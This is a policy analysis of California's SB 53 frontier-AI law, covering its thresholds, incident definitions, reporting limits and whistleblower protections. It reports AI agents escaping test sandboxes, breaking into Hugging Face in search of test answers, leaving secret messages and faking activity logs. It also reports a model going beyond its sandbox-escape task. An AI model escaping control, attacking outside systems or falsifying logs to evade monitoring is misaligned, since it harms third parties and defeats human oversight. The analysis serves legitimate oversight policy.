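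In its report, the working group was skeptical of thresholds based on company size. It noted that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could all look small by ordinary measures such as the number of employees, while a huge company in another industry could qualify when it was only experimenting with AI. SB 53 applies its revenue test only to companies that already meet the computation test, which avoids the second problem but not the first.

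According to SB 53's opening findings, smaller developers or those behind the frontier may one day pose risks that warrant new legislation. The annual review is poorly designed to detect this because its aims direct the department toward frontier models and well-resourced companies. The department may mention other developers in its report, but the signed law omits the July draft's requirement that the Attorney General send lawmakers a proposal if he found such a risk.

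### Alternatives to a computation threshold

The working group's report sorts the possible tests into four groups, based on the developer and on the model's cost, properties, and impact. It recommends starting with the purpose of the rule. For instance, a rule meant to protect startups might exempt companies with low revenue, while a rule against misuse might depend on what a model can do. The table lists spending and computation separately, though the report treats both as measures of cost.

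| Test | Case for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Developers can estimate it before training, using fairly well-established methods | It predicts danger poorly, and outsiders struggle to check it |
| Capability tests | They measure dangerous abilities directly, and outsiders can repeat them | Results come only after training, and experts disagree on which tests to trust |
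| Spending on training | It reaches well-funded laboratories that have little revenue | Costs are hard to compare between developers, and cheap models escape |
| Company size | It is simple and spares small businesses | It reveals nothing about the model |
| Number of users | It reflects how many people a failure could affect | It is unknown before release, and developers of open models may never know it |

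Capability tests fit SB 53's purpose best, since the law is about models that could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control. They could also keep pace with the technology without anyone having to update a numerical threshold. Rijo reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Under such a definition, the standard would rise as older models improved. But a company could not know before training whether its model would qualify, and the answer would depend partly on what its competitors had released.

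Several bills have set thresholds based on spending. SB 1047 included a threshold of $100 million in training costs. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank. The foundation adds that an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act reached some smaller models that cost at least $5 million to build. A spending test would cover a rich laboratory that has no sales, but it would not help with DeepSeek, which matters because it showed how much a developer can achieve cheaply.

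Supporters of computation thresholds generally accept these criticisms. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the thresholds imperfect but among the best options available. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that governments should use computation as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, then choose safeguards based on capability tests and risk assessments. The working group similarly wrote that computation should not be used alone.

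A two-stage test of this kind is probably the best option. California could lower the computation threshold and apply SB 53's full duties only to models above it that also showed dangerous capabilities. But someone would have to test the models between the new threshold and today's, and a new definition cannot require a company to run tests or give outsiders access. That would require a new duty, which the department's annual advice does not cover. The review is therefore better suited to adjusting a numerical threshold than to changing how the law selects companies.

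### The 2026 consultation and the first report

The California Department of Technology gathered input through a web form with separate fields for the three definitions and a space for other comments. Anyone could respond, including individuals not affiliated with an organization. The department also planned information sessions on how to take part. It said it would review only input submitted through the form before 1 June 2026.

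The department told respondents not to include confidential or proprietary information on the form. This was sensible because the process might end in publication, but it limited what the department could learn. Companies often keep their training computation figures secret, and those figures would show which models are close to the threshold and how many companies a change would affect.

The department reserved the right to publish every response with its sender's name. In May 2026, shortly before the deadline, its consultation page showed no responses. The closest public guide to the likely arguments is the feedback on the working group's draft report a year earlier. The group received more than 60 submissions, mainly from academics, businesses and civil society groups. Many respondents wanted thresholds that could change over time. Some considered thresholds based on computation necessary,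 while others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but everyone who discussed them agreed that they had serious flaws.

In one of those submissions, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) praised the draft for recognizing that different policies need different criteria for whom they cover. This point also applies to SB 53, which uses the same computation threshold for incident reports, transparency reports and safety frameworks. A lower threshold might make sense for incident reports, which require nothing of a company unless something goes wrong, even if it would be too low for the annual work of maintaining a framework. The department could raise this in its advice, but the three definitions it reviews apply across the whole law.

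The Department of Technology's first report, due by 1 January 2027, had not appeared in the California Legislative Counsel's register by August 2026. On 18 November, the Government Operations Agency published a separate document in response to Newsom's executive order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes that document's proposals, which include baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Taken literally, that would extend regulation far beyond today's frontier developers. The department is part of the same agency, according to the copy of SB 53 posted by the law firm Sidley, but it must still submit its own report to lawmakers on the three definitions.

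## Incident reports and what lawmakers will learn from them

The Department of Technology's advice deals only with who must obey SB 53. Lawmakers will learn what has gone wrong at those companies largely from a separate annual report, which the Office of Emergency Services must produce beginning on 1 January 2027.

An event can appear in that report only if it fits one of the law's four definitions of a critical safety incident, someone reports it, and the office reviews it. The office must then remove names and sensitive details and combine the incident with any others.

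### The four definitions

The table gives the decisive words of each definition, from AGORA's copy of the statute, with an invented event that would fall outside it.

| Kind of incident | Decisive words | An event that falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without permission | "results in death or bodily injury" | A foreign government copies the weights and nobody is hurt |
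| A catastrophic risk causes harm | "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | A model's cyberattack causes $900 million in damage and no injuries |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model | "causing death or bodily injury" | A model escapes onto the internet and injures nobody |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | A model lies during a test of whether it will lie |

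Under SB 53, a single minor injury is enough to make stolen weights or loss of control reportable, but financial loss does not count. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until someone was physically harmed as a result. That harm might come months later and be hard to trace to the theft.

The second definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk," which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. On the natural reading, such a risk materializes only when harm on that scale occurs. A lawyer could argue that smaller harm from the same type of event also counts, but then the thresholds would have little effect.

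Only the fourth definition can apply before anyone has suffered harm. It excludes evaluations, which is sensible because companies need to test whether their models deceive them without reporting every lie to the state. The deception must also occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", but the statute sets no baseline for measuring the increase.

The exclusion is harder to apply when a model does more than the test asked. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a case from April 2026, when a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a closed system and send word back. The model did so, then built a multistep route to the wider internet. The statute does not specify whether the exclusion would apply if a model deceived its developer during such extra steps. The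 company could argue that the test had invited the behavior, while a regulator could argue that the test ended when the model completed its task.

A September 2025 California State Assembly analysis said the reporting system would track "severe or high-risk events". The definitions cover severe events fairly well, but they include a high-risk event that has not yet caused harm only if the model deceived its developer.

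### Deadlines and review

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, but the developer decides whether an event qualifies. If it decides that an event does not, it files nothing, and the office may never learn of that decision. As ARI pointed out, SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

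The report can be short. The office's form must ask for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it, and must ask whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. The statute does not require the developer to explain the cause, estimate the damage or say what it has changed since. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but does not have to.

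The 24-hour rule applies only to "a critical safety incident" that puts lives at immediate risk, so the event must already meet one of the four definitions. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and is about to shut down a hospital's equipment. The escape is not a critical safety incident until someone is injured, unless the model also deceived its developer in the way the fourth definition describes. Read literally, the rule would not require a warning when one would help most, although a responsible company would surely give it anyway. A developer can give the 24-hour warning to the police or another authority instead of the Office of Emergency Services, but it must still send the office its ordinary report.

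Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal that accepts confidential reports from both the public and developers. The office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review the public's. The annual report covers only incidents that the office has reviewed since the previous report, so an incident reported only by the public may be left out.

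The yearly cycle can also delay information. If a developer discovered an incident on 20 December 2026, it would have until 4 January 2027 to report it. An annual report completed on 1 January could miss the incident, and lawmakers might not read about it until January 2028.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most important trial of these rules so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack with their usual safeguards reduced. AI agents running on the models found a previously unknown flaw in their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. The agents took about 17,600 actions online between 9 and 13 July, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026),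 a background paper for a hearing on 10 August.

At that hearing, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), a transcript of the hearing, shows that he did not say which threshold he meant. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, replied with a list that included computing power, money, 50 deaths or injuries and $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned deception in that exchange.

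Snow was right about three of the four definitions:

- **Model weights.** Even if the agents had reached a frontier model's weights, no one has reported a resulting death or injury.
- **Catastrophic risk.** The break-in resembled two of the listed types of catastrophic event, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. But the known harm was nowhere near 50 serious injuries or $1 billion.
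- **Loss of control.** The agents left the test environment without permission, which most people would call a loss of control. Again, no one was hurt. John Lindsay, who spoke for OpenAI at the hearing, declined to classify the event, noting that the term has both technical and legal meanings.

The deception definition is a closer call. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the research nonprofit METR found that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is deceptive, and developers use logs to monitor their models. But the definition requires an attempt to subvert "controls or monitoring", so it would matter whether the agents faked the logs to hide their activity from OpenAI or only to get a better score.

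SB 53 excludes an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it wrote that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED itself wrote that the models were told to hack but "were not told to leave the building". A company could reply that a hacking test with reduced safeguards invites a model to defeat whatever controls it meets, including those confining it to the test. But this argument would extend an exception for tests of deception to almost any dangerous test.

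The last condition gives the state a better argument. The agents were looking for test answers, and the break-in does not prove that they could kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars in damage. But they had found a new software flaw and attacked an outside company without human direction, and the law lists autonomous cyberattacks among the causes of catastrophic risk. Reasonable lawyers could disagree about whether the incident "demonstrates materially increased" risk.

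Snow spoke on 10 August, before METR published its findings late that month. His answer was defensible given what the public knew at the time, but the faked logs gave the office a reason to look again at the fourth definition. When Mission Local asked in September, a spokesperson said only that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is true of the law in general but does not explain how the office applied the deception definition.

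If the break-in had qualified, the 15-day deadline would have added little. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. Counting from 21 July, OpenAI's report would have been due by 5 August.

An earlier report would have been more useful. Mission Local reported that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and Snow told the hearing that the company had seen similar behavior from its agents in the weeks before the attack. If companies had been required to report control failures that had not yet hurt anyone, the state could have been alerted before the agents reached Hugging Face. But the alert might not have prevented the attack, because, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* observes, the office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behavior.

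Other incidents disclosed in the same months fall more clearly outside the law. Anthropic's Kyla Guru told the hearing that the company had searched about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models got into real organizations' systems. An outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models had not broken out of it. She described no deception, and one of the models was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models.

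### What the state withholds

SB 53 limits access to incident reports in several ways, and the limits for lawmakers differ from those for the public.

| Material | Can the public request it? | How might lawmakers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's report of a critical safety incident | No | The office or the Attorney General may send it to them |
| The annual incident report | Yes | The office must send it to them |
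| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | No | The law provides no specific route |

Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise gives people a right to see state documents. CalMatters (2025) criticized SB 53's transparency measures for stopping "short of full public visibility". But a company may describe its mistakes more frankly if its competitors and customers cannot read the reports.

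The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that another law prohibits the office from disclosing. Some of these omissions are plainly necessary. If agents escaped through a flaw that the company had not yet fixed, publishing the details could help someone else exploit it. But the flaw may also be what lawmakers need to understand. If they read only that a model escaped "through a software weakness", they would not know whether the weakness was unusual or whether every laboratory's test environment had it.

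The rule is looser for individual reports. The Office of Emergency Services or the Attorney General may send them in full to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and need only "strongly consider" the risks to secrecy and security first. A lawmaker could therefore learn more from a single shared report than from the annual summary. The statute gives legislators no right to demand a report, but they can ask for one at a hearing or use their powers under other laws.

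The summaries of internal-use risks, usually quarterly, are the most closely held. They concern some of the dangers that appeared at Hugging Face, such as a model getting around its developer's oversight. The office must restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know". Snow said its cybersecurity center would use the summaries to identify patterns of risk. But the annual report covers only critical safety incidents, and the clause that lets the office forward incident reports to lawmakers does not mention the summaries. SB 53 does not expressly prevent the office from describing general trends to legislators, but it does not require the office to do so.

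A company could thus accurately warn the state every quarter that its models were becoming harder to control, while the annual report, the only one of these documents lawmakers would receive automatically, could still correctly list no incidents.

### Anonymity when few companies report

The annual report must contain "anonymized and aggregated information". This works well for road accidents, where there are too many cases to identify each driver. SB 53 covers so few companies that the report may either reveal which company had an incident or leave out nearly all detail about what happened.

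Suppose the law covers eight companies and the office reviews one incident in a year. Readers learn almost nothing from the count alone, and a random guess at the company has a one in eight chance of being right. If the report adds that the incident happened during a test of an unreleased model, and only two of the eight were running such tests, the chance rises to one in two. Adding the month or a description of the victim would probably identify the company. Competitors can guess more accurately than other readers because each can rule itself out.

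The problem is worse when an incident is already public. If the office had counted the break-in at Hugging Face, a description of agents escaping a hacking test in July and attacking another technology company would almost certainly have identified OpenAI. But without those details, lawmakers could not tell whether to regulate the security of test environments, the monitoring of agents or the release of finished models.

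The statute also does not define how to count incidents when aggregating them. The July attack involved about 700 agents over several days. The office could reasonably treat it as one incident, since it came from one developer's testing and had one main victim, but someone studying how often agents misbehave might want to know how many agents were involved. If companies divide events differently in their reports, a change in the annual total could reflect their filing habits.

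Statistical agencies often withhold very small counts to protect identities. That practice might leave the SB 53 report empty. Combining several years of data would protect companies better, but lawmakers would wait longer for information about a technology that changes within months.

The office has better options. It could describe causes without dates, for example that an agent used a software-fetching service to leave a closed environment. It could ask a company's permission to name it. For incidents that are already public, it could cite the public accounts and keep only the additional details confidential, because naming a company that has already named itself reveals little. The statute does not define "anonymized", so it is unclear whether it would allow this last approach.

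The law does not set a minimum level of detail either. The report need not give the number of incidents of each kind, the harm they caused or the developers' responses. The law also does not provide for the office to recommend changes, as New York's law does for its reports, which are due from 2028. A one-page report giving only the total number of incidents might satisfy SB 53 and be of almost no use to a legislator drafting an amendment.

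### Events the report cannot count

The main criticism of this system is that it leaves out the evidence most relevant to whether the law is too narrow. Since the report counts only events that meet the existing definitions, it cannot show how many serious events fall outside them. Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing that the definitions leave "gaping holes" in what the state learns about significant cyberattacks that do less than $1 billion in damage.

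Events in 2026 show how large the gap could be. Between July and early September, the public learned of the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's three cases, at least one intrusion by a Meta system, and a May incident in which agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. Mission Local reported that SB 53 covered none of them. If the office recorded no other incidents, its first annual report would list none for a year with at least six known intrusions by AI systems. A legislator who read only that report could conclude that the law's definitions had missed nothing.

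Defenders of the law reply that the definition is deliberately narrow. The Reason Foundation praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms". A small state office also could not usefully investigate every failed test or strange output. But the break-in at Hugging Face was a demonstrated risk, and the definitions did not clearly cover it. A moderately broader rule would not necessarily produce too many reports to handle. Anthropic found three real intrusions in about 141,000 test logs, so a duty to report unauthorized access to outsiders' systems would have produced only three reports from that search.

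Another reply is that lawmakers learned about these events anyway. Snow acknowledged that the information had come from voluntary public disclosure, and Bauer-Kahan said that OpenAI's promised account would probably help more than anything filed under SB 53. Legislators questioned OpenAI and Anthropic at the hearing less than three weeks after OpenAI's announcement, rather than waiting until January for an anonymous summary.

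Voluntary disclosure is less dependable than that sequence suggests. Hugging Face detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. Anthropic searched its logs because of OpenAI's disclosure. The German incident became public because Reuters reported it. Each discovery depended on a victim, a competitor or a journalist, and without one of them an incident might have stayed secret. In July, KQED asked how many similar failures had occurred at companies that chose not to disclose them, and nobody in government could answer.

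Companies that disclose voluntarily can also decide what outsiders examine. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated activity from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. Mission Local reported that the researchers agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. SB 53's short form would not have required that information either. A mandatory report would have guaranteed that the state heard about the event, but the voluntary investigation produced much more detail.

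The Attorney General has stronger tools for getting facts from a particular company. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reported in October that Attorney General Rob Bonta had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI for details about its models' security. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported that Bonta sued the company in November and blamed the attack on its lack of safeguards. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that no annual summary would contain. But it begins only after officials suspect something, and it concerns one company's conduct, so it cannot show how often similar events happen across the industry.

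Lawmakers could also amend the definitions, and the public incidents give them reason to do so without waiting for the annual report. In August, OpenAI proposed a change that would have developers monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The wording would fit the attack on Hugging Face and does not require an injury.

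Developers would still not have to report stolen model weights, or an escape that stayed within their own network, until someone was injured. A duty to monitor also doesn't include a duty to report, so legislators would have to require developers to send the state what their monitoring found. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say one of California's remaining tasks is getting the government enough information on serious incidents.

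The Office of Emergency Services could address the gap without a new law. SB 53 specifies what the annual report must contain and must leave out, but does not appear to forbid a separate discussion of publicly known incidents that fell below the threshold. The office could list the incidents of 2026, explain which part of each definition they did not meet, and state how many reports it had received. Snow did not give a number when Bauer-Kahan asked in August whether any reports had come through the portal. Snow did say that the office was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with the Legislature if they needed to change.

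## Whistleblower channels and the Attorney General's annual report

Incident reports depend on companies admitting that something went wrong, but employees may know of an incident their company never reported or a safety test it skipped. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation when they tell officials, and it requires the Attorney General to summarize their disclosures for lawmakers every year.

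Concern that AI companies silence employees predates SB 53. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's non-disclosure agreements violated federal whistleblower protections. AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, lists SB 53 among the bills the case influenced. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, quotes William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, who told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that staff would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement that effectively barred them from criticizing the company.

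### Protected disclosures

The protections are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, which AGORA reproduces with the rest of SB 53. They bind every frontier developer, including those with too little revenue to count as large. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer may not punish such an employee, or use a policy or contract to silence one, for disclosing information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows either of two things:

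- a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety;
- the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports or false statements.

SB 53's danger clause adds the most to existing law because it lets a covered employee report a danger even if it breaks no rule. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry, but only when they report a suspected violation of law.

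However, the danger must be very large. LawAI points out that neither a risk of 49 deaths nor a risk of hundreds of deaths across separate incidents would qualify. A cyberattack of any scale would also not count if a person directed the model to carry it out. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that such activity can still be dangerous, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

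SB 53 doesn't say how likely a harm must be for a whistleblower's report of it to be protected. An evaluator who sees a 1 percent chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people has to guess whether a court would call that a "material" risk and a "substantial" danger. The evaluator needs reasonable grounds for believing that it is, but doesn't have to be right.

The violation clause also covers breaches of a large developer's own safety framework, because SB 53 makes those promises enforceable. If a company promises in its framework to run a test before each release and then skips it, an employee can report that without showing that anyone is in danger. This could reveal problems that incident reports miss. OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May 2026, two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, and probably had no incident to report at that point. An employee who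 reasonably believed that the company was breaching its framework could still have gone to the Attorney General. If a company makes few promises in its framework, its employees have little to report under this clause.

Covered employees can make these disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The law does not expressly protect going to the press, even in an emergency. The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although it receives companies' incident reports. LawAI notes that employees can still report violations of law to the office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. LawAI and Luskin doubt that "federal authority" clearly includes members of Congress.

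### The internal channel and remedies for retaliation

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report either kind of problem anonymously. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee accuses. Every frontier developer, large or not, must notify covered employees of their rights.

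LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify who made an anonymous report through the internal channel, especially if only a few people may use it, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to win a retaliation claim under SB 53. Someone who sincerely reports a weakly supported suspicion could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company fires them.

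An employee who sues must first show that the disclosure was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. A successful employee can recover attorney's fees. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. When deciding whether to issue it, the court must consider whether other employees would become afraid to speak.

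Luskin criticizes SB 53 for not specifying back pay or compensatory and punitive damages. She also notes that it permits arbitration agreements, which can keep a dispute out of court. A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would void such agreements. The omission of damages may matter less than she suggests, because SB 53's remedies add to those available under other California laws, and LawAI concludes that a whistleblower who sues could recover damages.

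California's Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million earns in about ten minutes. SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to retaliation, so the employee's lawsuit is a greater risk to a company than the fine.

### Three workers with the same concern

Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and the company decides to release it anyway. Three people who have seen the results want to tell the Attorney General. Their protection depends on their jobs and on whether the release violates the company's framework.

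| Worker | Statute that protects a report of a dangerous but lawful release | Statute that protects a report of a release that breaks the framework | Would the report count toward the Attorney General's annual summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on the company's staff | SB 53 | SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Yes, once the office has reviewed it |
| Staff engineer outside the safety team | Probably neither | Section 1102.5 | Probably not |
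| Contractor who tests models | Neither | Neither | No |

The evaluator is the clearest case, since assessing the risk of serious incidents is the evaluator's job.

The engineer's position depends on how courts read "responsible for". LawAI thinks the phrase probably covers most employees whose work relates to safety in some way, but could cover only the people on the safety team who handle catastrophic risks. The broader reading could include information security staff. SB 53 defines "critical safety incident" more broadly for whistleblowers than for company reports, so stolen model weights count if the theft leads to a loss of property, even if nobody is hurt. An engineer who guards the weights might therefore qualify, but one who speeds up training probably would not. Neither could be sure without a court ruling, which might come only after the company had fired someone.

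SB 53 expressly preserves section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code for employees who are not covered employees, so any employee can report a violation. LawAI counts this as one of the law's main successes. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy might not have broken any law. Now a large developer that ignores its framework breaks state law, so its employees can report it under section 1102.5.

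Contractors are worst off, because both statutes protect only employees. LawAI suggests that someone who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court to treat them as an employee. SB 53 also does not protect companies that evaluate models for developers, so a developer could drop an evaluator that reported concerns to the state. The signed text of SB 53 does not include contractors among the people it protects, although the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists them. Contractors can report critical safety incidents through the Office of Emergency Services' public portal, but SB 53 does not prohibit developers from retaliating against them.

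### The September 2025 amendments

Earlier drafts would have protected more people. Bennett's July 2025 analysis describes a version that covered every employee of a large developer. That version also barred developers from using contracts to stop outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk, or those firms' employees, from going to the authorities. The working group Newsom convened had also recommended protecting contractors and third parties, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

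Winshell found that legislators replaced dozens of lines of the bill between 2 and 5 September 2025, restricting who qualified for protection and what they could report. Bennett's September analysis confirms that the amendments removed contractors, and adds that this left outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, without protection. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that represents technology whistleblowers, and Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, had supported an early draft but told Winshell that the narrower version disappointed them.

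Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the result as a balance. He said that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information, and that wider eligibility would let more people use the protections unfairly. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee gave Winshell letters from companies and advocacy groups but withheld any direct communications with Wiener's office. Gandhi's account is therefore the best evidence that companies sought the change, but he did not say which ones.

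Legitimate concern about trade secrets does not fully explain the change. SB 53 protects disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, not to competitors or the public. California's general whistleblower law already let any employee report evidence of a violation to the government. A contract evaluator may also know as many secrets as one on staff, so employment status is a poor way to separate responsible disclosures from harmful ones.

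The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected more broadly, arguing that existing law was enough and that protecting only reports of illegal acts gave companies and workers a clear line. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* similarly argues that California already had significant general protections and that the new ones have serious side effects. The general law covers most violations of SB 53, but it does not help an employee who sees a grave danger in something that no law forbids. That is a real possibility when the technology is new and the statute leaves most safety decisions to companies.

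Under SB 53, an employee can report a violation before anyone is hurt, and the danger clause covers harm that may not have happened yet. Winshell's article overstates the law's limits by presenting it as protecting employees only after injury or death, unless they can predict a catastrophe. Three of the definitions of critical safety incidents do require harm, but the definitions determine which employees the law covers, not what they may disclose. Wiener was therefore right to tell the Public Press that the protection applied "before or after" harm. The article's comparison with other industries is stronger. Winshell found that federal laws on aviation, cars and railroads protect employees and contractors who report any safety hazard, with no threshold of 50 casualties.

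### What the Attorney General must report

Committee amendments in July 2025 added the duty to summarize whistleblower reports. Under section 22757.14(d), as Public.Law publishes it, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the Governor "anonymized and aggregated information" about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed since its last summary. The summary must leave out the same sensitive material as the annual incident report, along with anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality.

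Subdivision (d) requires information from the Attorney General but not recommendations, which the same section does require from the Department of Technology. The Attorney General's office could still add its own proposals, and it knows better than most agencies where the law is hard to enforce.

The wording leaves out several kinds of warning:

- **Internal reports.** Disclosures to a supervisor or through a company's anonymous channel do not reach the state unless someone forwards them.
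- **Reports to federal authorities.** SB 53 protects the employee who makes one but does not require anyone to tell California about it.
- **Reports from other workers.** The summary covers only covered employees' reports under the new chapter, so when legislators narrowed that group in September 2025 they also reduced the evidence they would later receive.
- **Reports that the office has not reviewed.** SB 53 orders the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, but it sets no similar duty for the Attorney General to review employees' reports.

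State law directs the Attorney General to refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. SB 53 leaves unclear whether a call that the office refers to another agency counts as one it has "reviewed".

If a summary contained no reports, lawmakers would therefore be unable to tell from the total alone whether employees had nothing to report, were afraid to report, confided only in their managers, or held jobs the law does not cover.

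Confidentiality will limit the detail in the summary even when there are reports. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. If the summary stated that an employee had accused a developer of skipping tests for biological weapons, the company would recognize the episode and might know that only five people were aware of it. The employee has more to lose from being identified than the company does, so the Attorney General's office has good reason to be vague.

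If the Attorney General's office received enough reports, it could still publish how many alleged a danger, how many alleged each type of violation, and how many led to an investigation. Legislators would learn which duties employees thought their companies were breaking, without seeing details of any one case.

The Attorney General may also send lawmakers individual reports from employees, on the same terms as incident reports. Those terms require the office to weigh secrecy and security but do not mention the employee's confidentiality, although the rule for the annual summary does.

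LawAI writes that the Attorney General's channel has no confidentiality requirement, but other rules partly make up for this. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist or competitor cannot obtain them through a records request. The hotline statute, which Bennett summarizes, also requires officials to keep the caller's identity and employer confidential during the initial review, though it does not clearly protect the employee after that.

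### New York's reliance on general labor law

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision. The ten sections of the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, cover subjects such as transparency, reporting, violations and rulemaking, and none deals with retaliation.

According to Whistleblower Network News, an early draft of the RAISE Act would have prohibited large developers from retaliating against employees who disclosed AI risks to their employer or the Attorney General, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation for each employee. Legislators apparently dropped the provision before they passed the bill in June 2025, which was before Governor Hochul negotiated her changes. In a September analysis, Bennett credited the bill with protecting employees and contractors but cited an earlier version. When the Future of Privacy Forum compared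 SB 53 with the bill then on Hochul's desk, it listed employee protections among the requirements found only in SB 53.

New York workers can instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which Hochul and the legislature expanded in 2021. Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains that the section protects employees who reasonably believe that conduct violates the law or poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. Conduct that poses such a danger does not have to be illegal or threaten 50 people. The expanded law also covers independent contractors, according to JD Supra.

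All three workers in the earlier example would probably be protected in New York, whether or not the release broke the company's framework. The remedies are also more explicit than in SB 53. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists punitive damages, a civil penalty of $10,000, compensation for future lost earnings and the right to a jury trial, and says workers have two years to sue. But the New York statute is unlikely to help someone who works at a laboratory in San Francisco.

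California will collect evidence from a small group of employees and report it every year. New York protects a much larger group but has no regular way of passing on what they disclose to lawmakers. The RAISE Act does not require an anonymous internal channel or an annual summary of whistleblower reports. The DFS office could discuss employees' warnings in the annual report it must produce from 2028, but it does not have to.

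### Use of the channel in 2026

No disclosure to the Attorney General under SB 53's whistleblower provisions appears to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about whether employees have used the channel, because the reports are confidential and the first summary is not yet due.

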